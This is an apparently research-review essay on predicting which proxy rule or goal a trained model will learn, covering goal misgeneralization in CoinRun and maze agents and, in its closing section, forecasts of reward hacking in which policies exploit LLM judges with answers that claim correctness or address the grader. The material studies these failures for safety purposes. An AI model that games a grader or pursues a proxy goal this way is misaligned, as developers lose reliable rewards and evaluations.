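In artificial tasks, researchers can make two rules fit the training data equally well. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". The training data contained no strings on which the two rules disagree.

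All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On the distinguishing cases, one cluster of models followed the counting rule and another the nesting rule. A third, smaller cluster unexpectedly accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule gets half of the invalid training strings wrong, so a designer who listed every rule that fits the training data would have missed it. The models in this cluster must have used something better on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to override it only on familiar kinds of strings.

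Models trained on sentences can split in the same way. *Sometimes I am a Tree* describes models trained to turn statements into questions and to copy statements. The training questions fitted both the linear rule (move the first auxiliary) and the hierarchical rule. When none of the copied statements had a clause nested in the middle, all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When only some did, runs could learn either rule. The runs that stabilized ended at 0% or 100% on questions where the two rules give different answers, while the rest kept switching back and forth during training.

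Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 models for each mixture of sentences. When 10% of the sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, average accuracy on the distinguishing cases jumped from near zero to about 80%, but individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Adding more sentences that favoured the hierarchical rule made runs more likely to learn it, but a few learned the linear rule even when all the sentences favoured the hierarchical one.

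This is why it matters whether a designer wants to predict one run or the distribution over many. Suppose 80% of runs learn the hierarchical rule. Someone who predicts that rule every time will be right for 80% of runs. Doing better would require information about the particular run, such as its initial weights. The 80% itself may still be predictable from the data and the model, but checking it takes many runs. An estimate from 80 runs has a standard error of

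√(0.8 × 0.2 / 80) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points, whereas a single run only shows that its outcome is possible. Even 50 failures in 50 runs are compatible (at 95% confidence) with a success rate of up to about 6%.

It may be possible to tell which rule a model learned in training without testing it on distinguishing cases. Li and colleagues examined where their models directed attention on ordinary strings. Some models had parts that consistently separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest, and these models usually followed the nesting rule on the distinguishing cases. Some of these parts worked against the nesting rule, so their presence can indicate the rule even when they don't help the model apply it. This method would be useful to a designer who can't construct distinguishing cases, but it requires knowing which rules to look for, and it can't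 prevent a model from learning the wrong rule because it works only after training.

### Detecting a feature and preferring it

Pretraining can considerably change which heuristic a model is likely to use. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. They also used the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words.

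They then fine-tuned the models on 20 ambiguous tasks, each of which paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". The test sentences separated the two features. The *linguistic bias score* is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the labels based on the linguistic feature. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature and 0 if it favours neither. If the labels and the answers are both evenly split between 0 and 1, the score equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of answers that follow the linguistic feature, so a model that follows it 90% of the time scores 0.8.

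Separate control tasks, in which only one feature predicted the label, tested whether the models could detect each feature at all. The models could detect most features even after little pretraining. The main exceptions were adjectives and one grammatical construction, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words detected poorly.

Preferring the linguistic features took far more text. To measure how strongly the models favoured surface features, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with distinguishing cases. This is the share at which linguistic features began to win overall:

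| Words of pretraining | Distinguishing cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | about none, though results were mixed |

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining mostly teaches a model which features matter, and to a lesser extent how to detect them. However, their control tasks measured accuracy, which can stay near its maximum while a feature becomes easier to extract. Some apparent changes in preference may therefore be due to better extraction, which would fit Lovering and colleagues' account. Measuring description length at each amount of pretraining would help settle this. The models trained on less text could also be smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the amount of text.

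A designer can't reliably predict which surface features a model will favour from how little computation they take. A transformer needs very little computation to find a sentence's length, but most of the models preferred the linguistic feature to length even when no training examples distinguished the two. They were much more inclined to use capitalisation and, to a lesser extent, the presence of "the" or the order of "the" and "a". What a model has learned from text can evidently matter more than how easily its architecture can compute a feature.

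### Preferences under ambiguous prompts

Models also have such preferences when they learn a task from examples in a prompt. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples whose labels fitted two features equally well. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then showed whether it was using sentiment or topic.

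The original GPT-3 and a version with additional training to follow instructions both strongly preferred sentiment to alternatives such as length or punctuation. On MNLI pairs, the original followed word overlap instead of entailment in 69.5% of the cases where the two gave different answers, compared with 39.2% for the instruction-trained version. Neither version showed a clear preference between whether a comment was toxic and other features, such as which religion it mentioned.

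These preferences were often hard to override. When the instruction-trained model was told to go by word overlap, its use of overlap fell slightly, from 39.2% to 35.4%. Even changing half the examples to distinguishing cases raised its use of overlap only to 51.9%. But when meaningful words replaced 0 and 1 as labels, the model's use of the text's genre (government documents or fiction) rose from 28.7% to 95.5%.

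The tests date from January 2023, and both models are long out of date. Results varied between o3's repeated runs on grid puzzles, which suggests that a newer model's preferences can be fairly stable on average even when the outcome of a single attempt is uncertain.

### Training a model out of a heuristic

If a designer knows which heuristic to expect, the obvious next step is to train the model not to use it. Several methods do this by first training a weak *bias model* that relies on the shortcut. In one of them, called debiased focal loss, the main model's error on each example is multiplied by

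(1 − p)^γ,

where p is the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label and γ is a constant. With γ = 2, an example that the shortcut gets right with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested what such methods do to a model's internal representations. They trained probes to detect whether a sentence pair fits the word-overlap or subsequence heuristic and measured *compression*, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. (In the palindrome example, it is 800/130 ≈ 6.2 for length and 800/350 ≈ 2.3 for symmetry.) Higher compression means that the feature is easier to extract. These are some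 of their results, with accuracy on the distinguishing cases in HANS:

| BERT model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Focal loss, bias model given the shortcut features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Focal loss, small general bias model | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

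The debiased models relied less on the shortcuts, but the shortcuts had become easier to extract. One plausible explanation is that a model has to recognise overlapping pairs to treat them with more caution. The fact that a feature is easy to extract after training is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it. Later training might revive the heuristic more easily in such a model, but Mendelson and Belinkov's comparison doesn't test that.

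Deleting a shortcut from the input may not remove the information it carries. In one experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, a model that predicted kidney injury from hospital records could rely on the time of day, which reflects hospital routines as well as the patient's health. After they removed the time of day from the input, the model performed about as well as before, and a probe could still recover the time from the remaining data with 85% accuracy.

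### Predictions that survive a change of seed, size or data

Predictions are most likely to hold across seeds when they concern what a network can't do or what its data don't teach. None of Li and colleagues' one-layer models learned the nesting rule with any seed. The 50 models that failed after training on data without nested clauses are a similar case. In both cases, a designer could be sure only that the models would not learn the intended rule. The one-layer models split between counting and checking the first bracket, depending largely on *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights.

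Such predictions can fail when the size of the model changes. Li and colleagues' models could learn either rule with two or three layers, but learned the nesting rule more often with two. Weight decay favoured counting in models with one or three layers and nesting in those with two. Zhao and colleagues found that three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on the distinguishing questions, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Small trial models are therefore an unreliable guide to the odds for a large one, yet developers can afford hundreds of runs only for a small model and may train the large one just once.

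To approximate repeated runs of larger models, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of pretrained Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the mixture was questions, the model with 0.5 billion weights learned the answer format in only some of its 80 runs, while the model with 1.5 billion weights learned it consistently. Greater size made the outcome more predictable in this case, but the experiment tested whether a model acquired a skill, not which of two rules it chose.

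Predictions also depend on the training data, and a general measure of data quality can't replace measurements of the features themselves. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) compares two artificial datasets. Dataset A had very regular background patterns and few clues to the label, while dataset B had less regular patterns and many clues. A score based on how well a small language model predicted each dataset ranked A above B with all three seeds. But after the background patterns changed, models trained on B were more accurate with two of the seeds, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and about as accurate as those trained on A with the third. Li designed the datasets to produce this reversal, and a score that ignores the labels was unlikely to detect clues to them. The result is therefore not evidence against measures like Marty and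 colleagues', which estimate how useful each feature is for the task.

In supervised training, then, the second premise of the argument about proxy goals holds only in a weaker form. A designer can often name the rules a model is likely to learn instead of the intended one, and can sometimes estimate how often each will appear with a particular model and dataset. But the designer usually can't tell before training which rule a particular run will learn, and it may be one the designer didn't anticipate. Adding cases that distinguish the intended rule from several likely substitutes is therefore safer than adding them for only the most likely one. The finished model still needs testing, even if earlier runs with the same data passed.

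## From a feature an agent detects to a goal it pursues

Most of the networks discussed so far label examples or answer questions. The findings about them help to anticipate proxy goals only if the last two premises of the argument hold, namely that reinforcement learning selects features in the same way as supervised learning, and that relying on a feature amounts to pursuing a goal or leads to pursuing one. Researchers have tested both premises mainly in small video games, where they can separate the source of the reward from whatever accompanied it in training.

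### Agents that run past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

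Langosco and colleagues trained other agents on levels where the coin was sometimes moved. Moving it in just 2% of the levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and moving it more often made it rarer still. Because an agent heading for the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident, they estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin during training missed it less often than this estimate implies, so they can't have ignored it completely.

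Agents relied on location more persistently in a maze game, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. To their surprise, the agents kept using location until the region was quite large. The result may differ from CoinRun because the mistake loses less reward in the maze. An agent that heads for the corner loses very little if the cheese is two squares away from it, but an agent that runs past a coin can lose the whole reward.

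Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not afterwards. Almost every real-world task meets both conditions, so they think whether goal misgeneralization occurs depends mostly on inductive biases, such as a preference for simpler features or denser proxies.

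Their example of a dense proxy is a maze with keys and chests, in which only opening a chest gives a reward and each chest uses up a key. The agents were trained with twice as many chests as keys, then tested with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. However, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of density, because keys were scarce in training and collecting all of them was also the right strategy there.

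### The yellow gem and the red line

In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. That would match Scimeca and colleagues' finding that their image classifiers relied on colour before anything else.

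Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first found that the agent could not always see both objects. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which makes the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. If these two events are independent, the agent would see only the gem in 40% of runs, and both objects or neither in 50%. An agent with no preference would reach the gem whenever it saw only the gem, and half the time when it saw both or neither, for a total of about 40% + 25% = 65% of runs. Visibility can therefore explain part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

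They then built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, in which both objects were clearly visible and had pure colours. A training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents, mostly in groups of 100 that differed only in the random seed. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random needed 96, so they could use the number of steps to measure how much skill an agent retained. Because agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, they counted choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

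Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this change, because the gem was the only yellow object in both tests.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose lies in the input representation. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either of these *channels*. On a black background, this determines which objects it can see in a later test:

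| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | sees both | sees only the gem | sees only the red line |
| Green | sees only the gem | sees both | sees only the green line |

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured the green line also tended to favour the gem over the red line, as the table implies. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75).

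Channels therefore explain much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. An agent that uses only the green channel detects a green line and a yellow gem equally well, so it would have no reason to prefer the line. An agent that does prefer the line must also be using shape, or comparing the green channel with the red one. Agent 8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about both colour and shape.

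Someone who knew only the encoding, in which yellow occupies two channels, could have listed red and green as the likely shortcuts and filled in the table before any training. They could also have expected trouble with a blue line, which shares no channel with a yellow one on a black background. Some agents did lose their skill when a blue line replaced the red one in mazes with textured backgrounds.

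But the encoding doesn't determine which channel a particular agent will use, since that varied with the seed. The regression doesn't help either, because it predicts one of a trained agent's choices from another. The encoding also wouldn't have predicted the result for 100 agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel on a black background. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected no ambiguity in this case and couldn't explain the result.

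Some behaviours were also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one, agent 439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its skill. If such a quirk appears in one run in 512, a designer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Extractability under reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) measured how hard each feature was to extract, which the maze experiments didn't do. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It adapted the method of Lovering and colleagues, who had found that a feature's description length and the number of distinguishing cases together predict which features a fine-tuned model will use.

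GPT-2 was trained to continue the beginning of a film review, using PPO, the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as in the maze and coin experiments. A second model rewarded positive text if the prompt contained the target feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating. Ordinary training prompts contained both features or neither. Prompts that distinguished the two features contained only the shortcut, such as a rating of 3 out of 10 followed by "review".

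Relative extractability is again the shortcut's description length divided by the target's, so a low value means a target that is comparatively hard to extract. These are the shares of distinguishing cases that the model needed before it earned high reward on such cases:

| Target feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The prompt starts with "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
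| Rating of 6 or more | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Even number of spaces near the start | The prompt starts with a dash | 0.19 | 0.5 |

With 24,576 training prompts, these shares come to about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 examples. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, the model needed no distinguishing cases. These results match the pattern Lovering and colleagues found under supervised learning, and they are the most direct support for the third premise.

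The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. At a share of 0.5, half the prompts have only the shortcut, a quarter have neither feature and a quarter have both. A model that always writes negative text is right on 75% of them, including every distinguishing case. GPT-2 seems to have learned something like this, because its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. It had stopped using the dash, but there is no sign that it had learned to count spaces.

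Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts in which the target appeared without the shortcut, a combination the model never saw in training. On these prompts, more distinguishing cases helped in the task with ratings, but mostly not in the tasks with harder targets. The model may have learned separate responses to the combinations it had seen instead of a rule about the target.

The study used small models, tested one pair of features at a time, and excluded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. Cruz and colleagues argue that developers also discard failed runs, but excluding them may hide cases in which reinforcement learning behaves less like supervised learning. In a separate test with strings of digits, reward varied more than the supervised results would suggest, and the models had more difficulty working out the target from the examples they saw.

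A more basic limit is that each episode was a single response to a prompt from a fixed collection. GPT-2's responses didn't affect which prompts it saw next, and every response received a score, so the experiment was close to supervised learning with scores in place of labels. It can't show what happens when an agent's choices determine its data, or when a proxy is denser than the reward, which are the two differences that made the third premise doubtful.

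### Why rare distinguishing cases may not be enough

When distinguishing cases are rare, an agent loses very little reward by pursuing a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. Suppose that total reward in a level always lies between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing cases. A policy that pursues the proxy does as well as possible in all the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below that of the best policy. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, only one whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may therefore return a policy that pursues the proxy.

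If the cheese is in the corner in 9,900 of 10,000 training mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner scores 1 in those mazes and, at worst, 0 in the other 100. Its average is 0.99, compared with 1.00 for a perfect cheese-seeker. A cheese-seeker that gets stuck in 2% of all mazes averages only 0.98, so training would favor the agent with the wrong goal. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the corner-seeking agent's average falls to 0, while the imperfect cheese-seeker still averages 0.98.

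Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that the theorem shows misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. A policy that goes to the cheese in 99% of mazes and stands still in the rest also averages 0.99, and nobody expects training to produce it. Extractability, density or some other bias is still needed to explain why an agent would learn to seek the corner. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a companion result for training without any distinguishing cases. If two objectives have the same best policies everywhere in training but very different ones elsewhere, training could return a capable agent that pursues the wrong objective.

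The share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed varied across experiments with three small grid games. Agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, both when the proxy was a corner and in a game with keys and chests. When the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay, 1% was enough. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these results mean a designer can't rely on one safe percentage.

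Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. The agent that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary would select those 100 mazes and raise the agent's average loss from 0.01 to 1. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary loses at most ε under any mixture of levels.

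This method is attractive because the designer doesn't need to know the proxy in advance. But the space the adversary searches must contain distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct in them. In the corner game, all the versions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried prevented misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. In the keys and chests game, one version did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past results, which were too low in levels with few chests, so it failed to detect the regret.

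A language model may be able to find the ambiguity before deployment. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo recorded runs of an agent in the cheese maze and asked how the agent's training might fail to generalize. In 80% of their queries, the response identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. GPT-4 Turbo also listed other possible flaws, but they don't report how many of these were real. The original maze experiment had been public since 2021, so GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have included descriptions of the experiment.

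### Forecasting which object an agent will seek

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict agents' goals directly from their training. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Many then learned to reach a second object. Some also trained with a distractor, an object that gave no reward. Afterwards, the researchers offered each of 298 agents all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and ran 100 episodes per pair.

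The agents' preferences among unfamiliar objects were largely consistent, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Agents trained to seek one object and then another still valued features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one.

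Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the gem experiment seemed to show. The encoding may be one reason, since red, green and blue objects each used a single channel in these mazes, while the yellow line had used two. The two experiments also used different networks. Shape didn't always matter more even within this study, where an agent trained on a red cross mostly sought crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mostly sought red things.

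The researchers' model of this process reproduces the difference. It gives every pair of features a similarity, which may be negative, and adds these up to get the similarity M between two objects. If training on an object g raises its value from 0 to V, the value of another object o becomes

V × M(o, g) / M(g, g).

For a red cross, the fitted similarities are 8.88 for cross with itself, 4.52 for red with itself and −0.41 for red with cross. M(g, g) is therefore 8.88 + 4.52 − 2 × 0.41 ≈ 12.6. The same calculation for other objects gives these values (it leaves out a small starting value in the full model):

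| Trained on | Same shape, different colour | Same colour, different shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | blue cross: 0.63 V | red ring: 0.25 V |
| Red diamond | blue diamond: 0.42 V | red ring: 0.47 V |

Across all agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of comparisons, or 79.0% when ignoring how often the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3% and 71.7%, respectively. Brown and Young calculated these percentages for the agents they had used to fit the model, but its error hardly rose for agents they had left out. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted those with two stages much better than chance.

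This is the best evidence so far that a designer can forecast what an agent will pursue, but only after training many similar agents. The model's 57 adjustable values were fitted to those agents' behaviour, not measured on an untrained network. Brown and Young also used a single network design and one seed per agent. The predictions would have failed if the seed had an overwhelming effect, but the study doesn't measure how much agents with the same training would differ from seed to seed.

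### Mistaking the object or having another goal

The agent that goes to the yellow gem may still have the goal of reaching a line and have only misidentified the object, just as a traveller who takes a stranger's identical suitcase still wants their own. If so, the error is in detection, and it would be misleading to say the agent has a different goal.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion for goal misgeneralization. They compare how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal, mostly with good moves, and if it is a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it according to a fixed table. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and its path is more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. The criterion worked as intended in a grid game. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location was about 8 million times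 more probable under the goal-seeking explanation than under the device explanation, while for a path that mostly wandered at random, the probability of goal-seeking was only 6.7%. But a program generated these paths to imitate different kinds of failure, so the test didn't involve trained agents. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

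The criterion of retained skill and consistent pursuit distinguishes a goal from incompetence, but it can't show whether an agent has a different goal or has mistaken one object for another. A traveller who mistakes someone else's suitcase for their own also walks competently and consistently towards it.

When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall in CoinRun permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. If it had mistaken the wall for the coin, it should have stopped there. The agent was therefore moving right, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as seeking the coin's old location. The agent's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A designer who predicted "the end of the level" as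 the proxy goal would have been right about the critic but only roughly right about the agent's behaviour.

It is less clear whether moving right counts as a goal. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so the game rarely tests whether an agent would go left to get further right later. The maze with the cheese is a better test because its paths wind. Agents often had to move away from the upper right corner before they could reach it, and they managed that. Their behavior meets the broad definition of a goal that Shah and colleagues use. Neither game shows that an agent predicts the outcomes of its actions and chooses among them, which is what Ngo and colleagues mean by a goal.

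The gem is a weaker example of an agent pursuing a different goal. In training, the reward came only from yellow lines, so training didn't determine whether the goal was colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. Also, an agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it isn't rejecting the line when it goes to the gem. A further test would be to offer the agent a yellow line and a yellow gem together. If it reliably chooses the line, it can distinguish the shapes, and its visits to the gem in other tests would look like a second choice. If it chooses each equally often, there is no reason to think it has a goal about lines.

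Whether the agent has the wrong goal or has misidentified the object doesn't matter for predicting its behaviour in a given situation, and training on cases that distinguish the intended object from the proxy can correct either problem. The difference matters when the agent's perception improves. With a better camera, an agent that wants lines would go to the line, but an agent that wants yellow things would only find them more efficiently.

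Language models make the question easier to study, because they can receive the goal in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the open model GPT-OSS-20B can reach a goal square on a grid written as text. The researchers trained probes to recover the model's internal map of the grid, and found that on average 57.9% of its bad moves would have been good ones if that map were correct. This suggests that many failures came from a wrong map, not from failing to pursue the goal. But in an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards any given square, so even random moves would often count as good on the decoded map. Changing the model's internal state at a single layer also didn't reliably change its moves, so the experiment doesn't establish that the decoded map guides them.

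The clearest sign of something like a second goal in GPT-OSS-20B is that it moves towards keys it has no use for. When Arghal and colleagues placed a key in a grid that had no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. The model perceived the key correctly, and the prompt explained what keys were for. Arghal and colleagues hadn't trained the model on grids in which keys went with reward, so it already had this preference. They suspect that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

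## Predicting which flaw in a reward a language model will exploit

A language model already has many tendencies when reinforcement learning begins, such as GPT-OSS-20B's habit of collecting useless keys. If the reward has a flaw, these tendencies may determine which exploit the model learns. Two studies from late 2026 used such tendencies to forecast reward hacking before training.

Both studies train models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and a grader gives each one a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and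 the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO can therefore reinforce an exploit only if the model sometimes produces it, and how strongly it does so depends on the rewards of the other responses in the group.

### Exposure

When a simple program can't check an answer, developers often use a second language model, called a *judge*, to compare it with a reference solution. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied 14 patterns of such answers, including stray symbols, unsupported claims to be correct and text that addresses the grader. For seven judges, it measured each pattern's *false-positive rate*, the share of 471 mathematics problems on which the judge accepted it. One judge's rate was at most 0.4% for every pattern. Another's was 84.7% for one pattern and close to zero for the others.

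A policy can exploit a flaw only if it produces the pattern that the reward wrongly accepts, so Lyu and colleagues also measured propensity, or how often the policy produces each pattern. They predicted that a policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest *exposure*, which is propensity multiplied by the false-positive rate. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of times the pattern is rewarded per step.

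Suppose a policy produces pattern A in 2% of its responses and pattern B in 1%, and the judge accepts A 61% of the time and B 90% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the policy earns rewards for

- pattern A: 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 times per step
- pattern B: 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3 times per step

Someone who tested only the judge would expect the policy to exploit B first, but exposure predicts A.

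The policy in the experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too rarely for exploitation to develop in a run of 300 steps. The researchers therefore made it more likely to produce them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of those answers with the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third.

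Of the 36 main runs, 33 started from these versions and three from an unseeded control. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs.

| Measure | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
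| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance. The false-positive rate has a high AUROC because it rules out the many patterns that a judge nearly always rejects. Exposure is most useful for choosing among the rest. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

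A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Of two closely related judges, one was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers and the other was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one.

The 12 runs start from only three fine-tuned policies, so they aren't 12 independent tests. Seeding also made propensity and the false-positive rate vary independently, which gave exposure more chance to outperform either factor than it might have had in ordinary training.

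### Forecasts recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training them. From the main runs, they estimated that a policy starts exploiting a pattern after about 280/x steps, where x is the pattern's expected number of rewards per step. This relationship makes sense if a policy needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses before it starts exploiting a pattern.

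Four of the ten runs simulated a repaired judge, with a rule that always rejected one of the patterns. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth, the judge accepted exposure's predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more often than it accepted the starting policy's average response (26%). Responses with the pattern therefore had almost no advantage over the others in their group, and exposure doesn't take this comparison into account.

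For the other six runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, at a combined 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted a different pattern than the false-positive rate did (four runs) or than propensity did (two runs). Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six. The model also began to exploit that pattern within the predicted window in each run, though the windows were wide. One forecast was step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153, and exploitation began at step 60. In all six runs, exploitation began earlier than the central forecast.

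Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of these six runs, the policy later switched to the other seeded pattern. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. Then another pattern can earn a positive advantage on average only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still occasionally produces it. A developer who cares about the finished model should therefore look at the false-positive rates as well as the exposures.

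These results come from one small policy, integer-answer mathematics and 14 known patterns. A larger policy might find an exploit that isn't on the list. Because of the seeding, the experiments also don't show how exploits arise from natural propensities.

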